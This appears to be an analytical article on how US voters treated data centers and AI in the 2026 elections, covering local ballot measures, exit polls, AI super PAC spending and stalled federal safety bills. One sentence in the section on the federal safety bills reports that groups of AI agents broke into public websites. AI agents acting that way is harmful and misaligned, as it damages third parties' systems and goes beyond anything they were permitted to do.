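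News headlines misleadingly called this a vote in favor of data centers. Greenwood (2026) noted in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the existing project. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed it, said it could have applied to other businesses and would have been a financial burden for such a small city. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against the amendment, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome.

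Lundry's explanation fits Wilmington and Harwood better than Grove City, where voters could picture the data center but couldn't vote on it alone, since Issue 28 would also cover a large factory. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had a similar problem. The township couldn't control a developer's plans for a data center at a former power plant unless it adopted zoning, which passed with just 53% of 627 votes. A resident who opposed the data center might still not want zoning rules. So procedural measures may do worse both because they are abstract and because they affect more than data centers.

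Five procedural measures are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Harwood alone lowers their average from 57% to 51%. In the spring, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an earlier procedural measure, which requires a public vote on certain tax districts worth $10 million or more. All the moratoriums were in Maine and most of the advisory questions were in Illinois, so differences between types of measure could partly be differences between places.

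### Whether these towns were typical

Towns with angry residents are more likely to hold such votes. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reported that, in a September count, citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot and local governing bodies had referred the other seven. Petitions that attract too little support never reach voters. In Joplin, Missouri, for instance, opponents of a data center collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. The 46 wins therefore don't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

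Selection can also work in the other direction, because officials in some of the most hostile places may have acted before anyone needed a petition. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), while only 18 communities there voted on data centers in November.

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in a national NBC News exit poll would oppose a new data center in their community. A CBS News exit poll also found 76%, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. These figures almost match the median restrictive vote of 77%, so the towns that voted were probably not much more hostile than the country as a whole. But opposing a data center in a poll is easier than writing a ban into a city charter, and the exit polls don't show how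 many voters elsewhere would support such a ban.

### Opposition by distance

Opposition grows as the hypothetical data center gets closer. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers at three distances, and Lundry reported the results:

| Location of the data centers | Opposed |
|---|---|
| United States | 40% |
| New Jersey | 52% |
| Respondent's own town | 65% |

On the national question, supporters also made up 40%. At least 25% of voters, nearly two in five of the local opponents, must therefore oppose a data center in their own town without opposing data centers nationally. These views aren't necessarily inconsistent, because noise and construction traffic affect the neighbors, while people anywhere in the country can use the AI that the data center runs.

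The November results are therefore limited evidence of how voters view AI. Someone who wanted fewer data centers to slow AI would have a reason to oppose them anywhere. The share who opposed them nationally, 40%, is well below the 64% of American adults who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, although the two surveys covered different populations.

### Were these votes to slow AI?

Nobody could vote on the pace of AI in November, and a data center is the closest thing to AI that a town can refuse. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, argued that the election gave Americans a tangible way to fight back against an industry whose power they resent (Mansoor, 2026, in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*). Lundry disagrees, calling it "an affordability election" in which data centers were the part of the cost of living that people could see and vote against.

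Voters' stated reasons mostly support Lundry. The firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, with funding from OpenAI, and 23% named higher electricity bills as a worry about data centers. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid followed at 15% each, and water use at 13%. OpenAI depends on data centers and has an interest in hearing that people object to their bills, which a company can offer to pay, rather than to AI. But the reasons opponents gave Gallup also point to local and environmental concerns.

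The best evidence that opposition to data centers is separate from opinions about AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Between the center's surveys in February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same months, there was no significant change in how many people expected AI to affect the country negatively or thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the 12-point rise. The center also compared people by how much they had used AI in the past month:

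| Use of AI | Expect AI to affect the country negatively | Oppose data centers in their area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy AI users were only four points less opposed to data centers than people who never use AI, although they were 25 points less likely to expect AI to harm the country. If people opposed data centers mainly because they feared AI, the difference in opposition should have been much larger.

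Harvard's Salata Institute for Climate and Sustainability reached a different conclusion about electricity bills in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That link shrank by about half once the researchers accounted for expected effects on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

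"Quality of life" is so broad that answers about it may partly restate whether someone likes the project. For example, a person who already opposes a data center will probably say it would make the area worse. The survey also predates most of the rise in opposition, since respondents were almost exactly neutral about data centers on average. It apparently included no questions about AI's effects, so it can't show that AI mattered less than noise or traffic.

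Some of the anger was about how officials and companies had behaved. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize a petition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she didn't oppose AI but found the industry's conduct "predatory". She thought there would have been less opposition if the process had been fair from the start. Nearly 77% of Upper Sandusky's voters voted to ban data centers, according to The VW independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters passed a ban by two to one and recalled three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta.

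The measures that would have given residents more of a say did worst. People who resented being left out of a decision seem to have preferred making it themselves, with a ban, to setting up a fairer process for future decisions.

AI was probably a bigger motive than the 15% in TrueDot's survey suggests, since the AI Policy Institute found that AI guardrails reduced opposition to a local data center by a third. But most of the evidence points to local concerns. The November votes therefore show that people will vote for a specific restriction that slows AI as a side effect, but not that they would vote for a compute cap or a licensing law, which would leave their town unchanged.

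### Why the measures kept their majorities

Support for ballot measures often erodes during a campaign. Proposition 37, California's food-labeling measure, lost about 22 points among voters with an opinion. Support for the data center measures may also have eroded, from an even higher starting point, but few pollsters survey towns this small, so it is hard to tell. Even if the median data center measure had lost another 22 points, it would still have won with 55%.

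Opponents of the food labels and Washington's carbon fee had argued that those measures would raise household costs. This time the argument about costs favored restriction, because many voters expected higher bills if the restriction lost. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data center would raise their electric bill. Voters also seem to have been aware that a town might give up jobs and tax revenue by restricting data centers. Nearly two-thirds of people in the Salata Institute's survey expected a data center to create long-term jobs.

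Many voters may have doubted the promises or thought them too small. More than 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, wanted data centers that receive certain tax breaks to post a bond guaranteeing the local revenue they promise. Offering residents money didn't work well either, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

Supporters had also made up their minds early. Huffman said that collecting signatures was relatively easy because people "already knew about the issue." An advertisement is less likely to change the mind of someone who has followed a local dispute for months than of someone who likes a proposal they have just heard about.

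The choice was also clear, because voters who wanted no data center could vote against a rezoning or for a ban. The restrictive side won both kinds of vote. Although a ban changes the law, it keeps the town as it is, so a cautious voter could see "yes" as the safe choice. In Harwood, the cautious choice was "no" because the data center was coming anyway and the new rules might have cost the town money.

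It is unclear how much either side spent on these measures. Developers may have had less reason to spend than the food and oil companies did, since a developer that loses a vote in one town can look for another. Harwood's mailers are the best-documented paid campaign against a restriction, and Harwood is the only place where the restriction lost. That fits the idea that paid opposition works. But the mayor also opposed the measure, its wording was procedural, and it would not have affected the data center, all of which could also explain the result. Opposition from local officials was not enough to sway voters in Wilmington or in Ashville, Ohio, where about 80% chose to overturn what their councils had approved.

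A statewide vote would be a harder test, and Ohio may hold one in 2027. Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The group failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures in time for the 2026 ballot, but nine Ohio communities passed local measures modeled on its proposal. Record turnout in November made the group's task harder, according to *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026), presumably because the number of signatures it needs depends on turnout.

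Many of the people voting on a statewide ban would also live far from any proposed site, and the industry would have a reason to pay for television advertisements. In Stockton's New Jersey survey, opposition to data centers in the state was 13 points lower than opposition to them in the respondent's own town. If the same gap held in Ohio, a ban like those that averaged 71% in November would have about 58% support statewide. Proposition 37 lost after starting at about 71% among voters with an opinion, so 58% would leave little margin against a well-funded opposition campaign.

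## Congress and the 2026 elections

Local voters can decide directly whether to restrict data centers, but in congressional elections they choose between candidates who disagree about dozens of issues. On November 3, 2026, the day local voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they could, Democrats won both houses of Congress. By then, Congress had passed none of the main bills on the safety of advanced AI, although large majorities support similar rules in polls. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. It may be easier to use public opinion to stop a law than to pass one, though the Senate vote had other causes too.

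### How many people voted on AI

Politicians can safely ignore a large majority if the issue has low salience, meaning that it matters much less to voters than other issues. But a 5% minority that votes solely on that issue can decide a close race.

More Americans came to see AI as a policy priority during 2026, but the share remained small. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported a September survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in which 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but far below the shares who named the cost of living and jobs.

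Four estimates of how many people voted on AI or data centers in the midterms range from 1% to 56%. Lundry compared three of them. The fourth comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, discussed the estimate at a Newsweek event that Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
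| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

The first two polls agree more closely than they seem to. NBC's 56% combines 23% who called data centers a "crucial" factor and 33% who called them a "major" one, and the 23% is close to AP's figure. NBC also let voters call as many issues important as they liked. Ninety percent said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, said a majority of voters had called data centers a top issue. That description is generous, because at least four other issues ranked higher.

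TrueDot's question could instead understate concern about data centers, because respondents could pick only one most important issue. Someone who blamed data centers for their electricity bill might well have picked the cost of living. Data centers came 14th out of 15 issues. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but Cygnal's number was even lower.

Few voters ranked AI first, but many wanted the government to act on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek event that voters "weren’t really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt the world was slipping out of their control. A candidate could appeal to that mood without mentioning a specific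 policy such as a compute cap or a licensing agency.

### TrueDot's experiment with the question

TrueDot also measured how much a question's wording affects the number of people who say an issue influenced them. It randomly split its 1,952 respondents into two halves and asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. In that half, 57% said "a lot" or "some".

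The second half first answered a yes-or-no question about whether those positions had influenced their vote at all. Only people who said yes were asked how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence.

Because respondents were assigned a version at random, the wording almost certainly caused the 24-point gap. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error for the gap is only about plus or minus four points. Most polls on AI policy don't test the effect of wording this way.

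The first version is worded as if data centers had some influence and only the amount were in question, so a person who never thought about them has to contradict the question to say so. People can simply answer "no" to the second version, which makes 33% the more believable figure, although a few may have said "no" to avoid a follow-up question. If the same change of wording had the same proportional effect on NBC's poll, its 56% would fall to about 32%.

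Even the lower figure depends on people knowing why they voted as they did. A loyal Democrat who disliked data centers could truthfully say the issue mattered, even if they would have voted for any Democrat. To find out how many votes changed, a pollster would need to interview the same people before and after they learned the candidates' positions, or randomly vary those positions in descriptions of invented candidates.

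A small group of single-issue voters can still decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters decided on data centers alone, and four-fifths of them backed the candidate who was tougher on data centers. Compared with an even split, that would add 1.8 percentage points to the candidate's margin, enough to decide a race won by one point. It wouldn't by itself account for the result in Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won by about five points.

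In a Hart Research exit poll, battleground voters trusted Democrats more on AI data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group, publicized the result. But voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on nearly every issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026), so the lead on data centers may partly reflect a good year for the party.

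Results for individual members of Congress are similarly hard to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated lawmakers' records on AI and classed as AI "boosters" 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost. Showing that their records hurt them would also require the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similar districts. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures, and this conclusion fits the polls best.

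### Campaign money on both sides

The technology industry paid to defeat California's billionaire tax, and it also prepared to spend heavily on congressional elections. It did so mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman were also among its largest donors.

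Groups that favor stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the races, compared with $27.9 million by groups that favor light regulation, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Another tracker, which Stan cited, counted $79 million in all. Much of the money for stricter rules came from Anthropic, an AI company that gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers gave directly to the network's super PACs.

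| Group | Main backers | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | technology investors and OpenAI's president | lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First (stricter rules) | Anthropic and its staff | its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (stricter rules) | AI workers and teachers' unions | all five candidates it opposed lost |
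| Tomorrow Together (stricter rules) | Democratic donors | all six candidates it opposed lost |

Gage combines the last two rows into a record of "11 for 11", but this counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him, so only ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and his is the only defeat that a Democratic wave can't explain.

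Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties on the same issue. Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, while Republicans it backed in Texas, Alabama and Florida lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Republican it backed lost and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future won. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than their position on AI or the money behind them.

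Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than it did on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Estimates of the amount range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline" and won. The industry's money may even have helped Andrews by letting her connect Graham with data centers.

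The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a prominent supporter of regulation and an author of New York's RAISE Act, according to Sledge. Most of the money came from Public First, which backed Bores, but he finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without gaining an opponent of regulation.

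After that primary, the industry largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have wanted to claim credit for easy victories, a strategy White (2026) describes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left after the election.

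The food-labeling and carbon-fee campaigns showed how well-funded opponents can attack a particular law. The midterms did not test this for AI, because no AI law was on the ballot and the side that wanted one spent more. A federal licensing bill would give the industry a more specific proposal to attack, and voters would not see most of the lobbying on it.

### The federal safety bills

Congress had several AI safety bills before it in 2026. Most had sponsors from both parties, and several resembled rules that do well in polls.

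| Proposal | What it would have required | Where it stood before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI, which developers would have to join | sponsors were asking for a vote |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill (FRONTIER Act) | federal rules for AI, with a three-year override of state laws in the June draft | no House vote |
| Lieu–Moran and Kennedy bills | a "kill switch" for AI systems | not enacted |
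| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | a duty to design against catastrophe, and government power to block unsafe models | talks at a standstill |
| Anthropic's draft | government power to block a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | leaked in October |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2025. It would put the testing program in the Department of Energy and fine companies at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. In September 2026 they pressed Senate leaders for a vote after groups of AI agents broke into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

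Hawley did not speak for most Republicans. At a hearing later that month, he also proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described that position as at odds with much of the party and the White House.

The negotiations led by Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had better prospects because the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took part. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was the lead Democrat. Under their draft, companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, added that a company could challenge the decision in federal court and that the draft would override state AI laws. Senators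 disagreed over who should run the safety tests, with Klobuchar wanting developers to work with government experts.

Those talks stalled within three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said the committee couldn't consider a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

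Even the simplest proposal ran into trouble. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a kill switch for AI that companies, rather than the government, would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Kennedy said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

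Safety advocates who wanted stronger regulation opposed Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October. They called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required a license for the outside evaluators who tested models. The government would have had to convince a court before it could block a model, whereas the Senate draft would have left the company to go to court afterward. That difference could decide whether a risky model stayed on the market during a dispute, but a poll question about "letting the government block unsafe AI" would describe both drafts equally well.

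Public opposition isn't listed as an obstacle in any of these accounts. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and negotiators couldn't agree on a text. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that there would be no action on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election, and said Congress should not "smother American innovation". President Trump, who could have vetoed anything that passed, called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Yet 71% of likely voters had supported mandatory safety tests in AIPI's June survey, even after reading objections. Most of the support for these measures therefore remained when the bills stalled.

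### The 99–1 vote and later attempts at preemption

The industry's main goal in Congress is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition of some federal broadband funding. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only opposing vote.

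The 99 votes to remove the ban greatly overstate how many senators opposed it. Blackburn and Cruz had negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. When Blackburn abandoned the deal, the ban no longer had enough votes to survive, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Some of the 99 probably just did not want to be on the losing side of an unpopular cause.

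Public opinion was only one of the pressures on them. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had objected to the ban, and such officials in both parties have reason to defend their states' powers whatever voters think of AI. Musicians matter in Tennessee politics, and children's safety groups lobbied too. Many of these people could point to existing laws they would lose, while a federal safety bill offers protections nobody has yet.

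Voters do seem to dislike the policy. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, only 16% favored full preemption. Democratic groups ran ads attacking House Republicans in competitive districts for their 2025 votes (Curi, 2026, *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*). Several of those Republicans lost. But they had voted on an enormous budget bill that also cut taxes and health spending, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought about state AI laws.

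Supporters of preemption kept trying. Late in 2025, Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill but dropped the idea. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't repeal those laws by itself.

In 2026 the proposals changed from simply banning state AI rules to replacing at least some of them with federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the first version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft and Anthropic's draft also included some preemption. After criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

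This exchange makes the 16% figure harder to interpret. A voter who opposes canceling state laws might accept it in return for a strong federal law. Similarly, most people who preferred a ban on advanced AI to no regulation preferred guardrails to the ban. Pollsters could test this by describing a particular federal law and the state laws it would replace, then asking whether people want the federal law, the state laws or both.

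### Why stopping a law is easier

A federal bill has to get through several stages, and opponents can stop it at any one of them. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance at each of four stages: passing the House, getting through a Senate committee, getting 60 votes on the Senate floor and getting the president's signature. If the stages were independent, its overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. In reality the stages are linked, since a bill that wins over the Senate is more likely to win over the president, but each one still gives opponents another opportunity to block it.

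The same obstacles hurt both kinds of AI bill. Congress passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal testing requirement, each of which would have changed existing law. Most voters agreed with the first outcome and disagreed with the second. Whether voters got the outcome they wanted therefore depended less on the force of public opinion than on whether they wanted the law to stay as it was.

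States don't reliably follow majority opinion either. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support in each state for 39 policies in areas such as abortion, law enforcement and health care. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

These two findings are compatible. If raising support from 55% to 75% raised the chance of a law from 30% to 60% (invented figures), legislators would clearly be responding to opinion, but they would still defy a three-quarters majority 40% of the time. The veto of SB 1047 and the failure of most state moratorium bills are therefore not surprising. Lax and Phillips also found that policy matched opinion more often on salient issues, so AI's growing salience should help supporters of popular AI rules. However, results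 for state policies may not apply to Congress, where most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate.

How important an issue is to the public can also affect which opinions politicians measure. Druckman and Jacobs (2006), in *Lumpers and Splitters*, examined the private polls that President Richard Nixon's White House commissioned. On issues that the public considered important, Nixon's staff collected and used polling data on specific policies. On less important issues, they relied on the public's general ideology.

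If politicians still work this way, they had little reason until recently to find out whether voters preferred required review to voluntary review. They could treat AI as a question of being for or against regulation, or for or against the technology industry, and overlook the details on which AI policies differ. But one president's polling in the 1970s is limited evidence about Congress today, and advocacy groups now give lawmakers policy polls for free. As the surveys on SB 1047 showed, those polls can contradict each other enough for lawmakers to ignore them.

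### What the new Congress has announced

Democrats take control in January 2027, and their leaders on the issue have so far made firmer promises to investigate than to legislate. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would need new forests for all the subpoenas they would issue. Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus and cosponsored the proposal to ban superintelligence, called the results only an "early tremor" before something much larger, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Before the election, Ted Lieu had privately proposed that a Democratic House create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

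Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's approval, but he can veto its bills. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, if every Democrat voted in favor, they would still need four Senate Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and, in a full House, 29 Republican representatives. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also pointed to Trump's veto as a limit on what Democrats can do.

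Hashim nevertheless expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, with narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim reasons that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, that members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, and that Trump might sign a bill to avoid losing again. The claim about super PACs is the best supported, since Leading the Future lost its competitive races. The other two depend on how Trump and the remaining Republicans interpret the election, and few of their voters ranked AI as their main concern.

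Technology journalist Casey Newton, as summarized by Newsroom America, is more cautious. After 2016, lawmakers denounced social media companies at hearings for years but never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. Newton also warned that AI is harder to regulate than data centers are to ban. Democrats who campaigned against data centers have promised their voters something fairly easy to recognize, but few of those voters have told them which AI models the government should be able to block.
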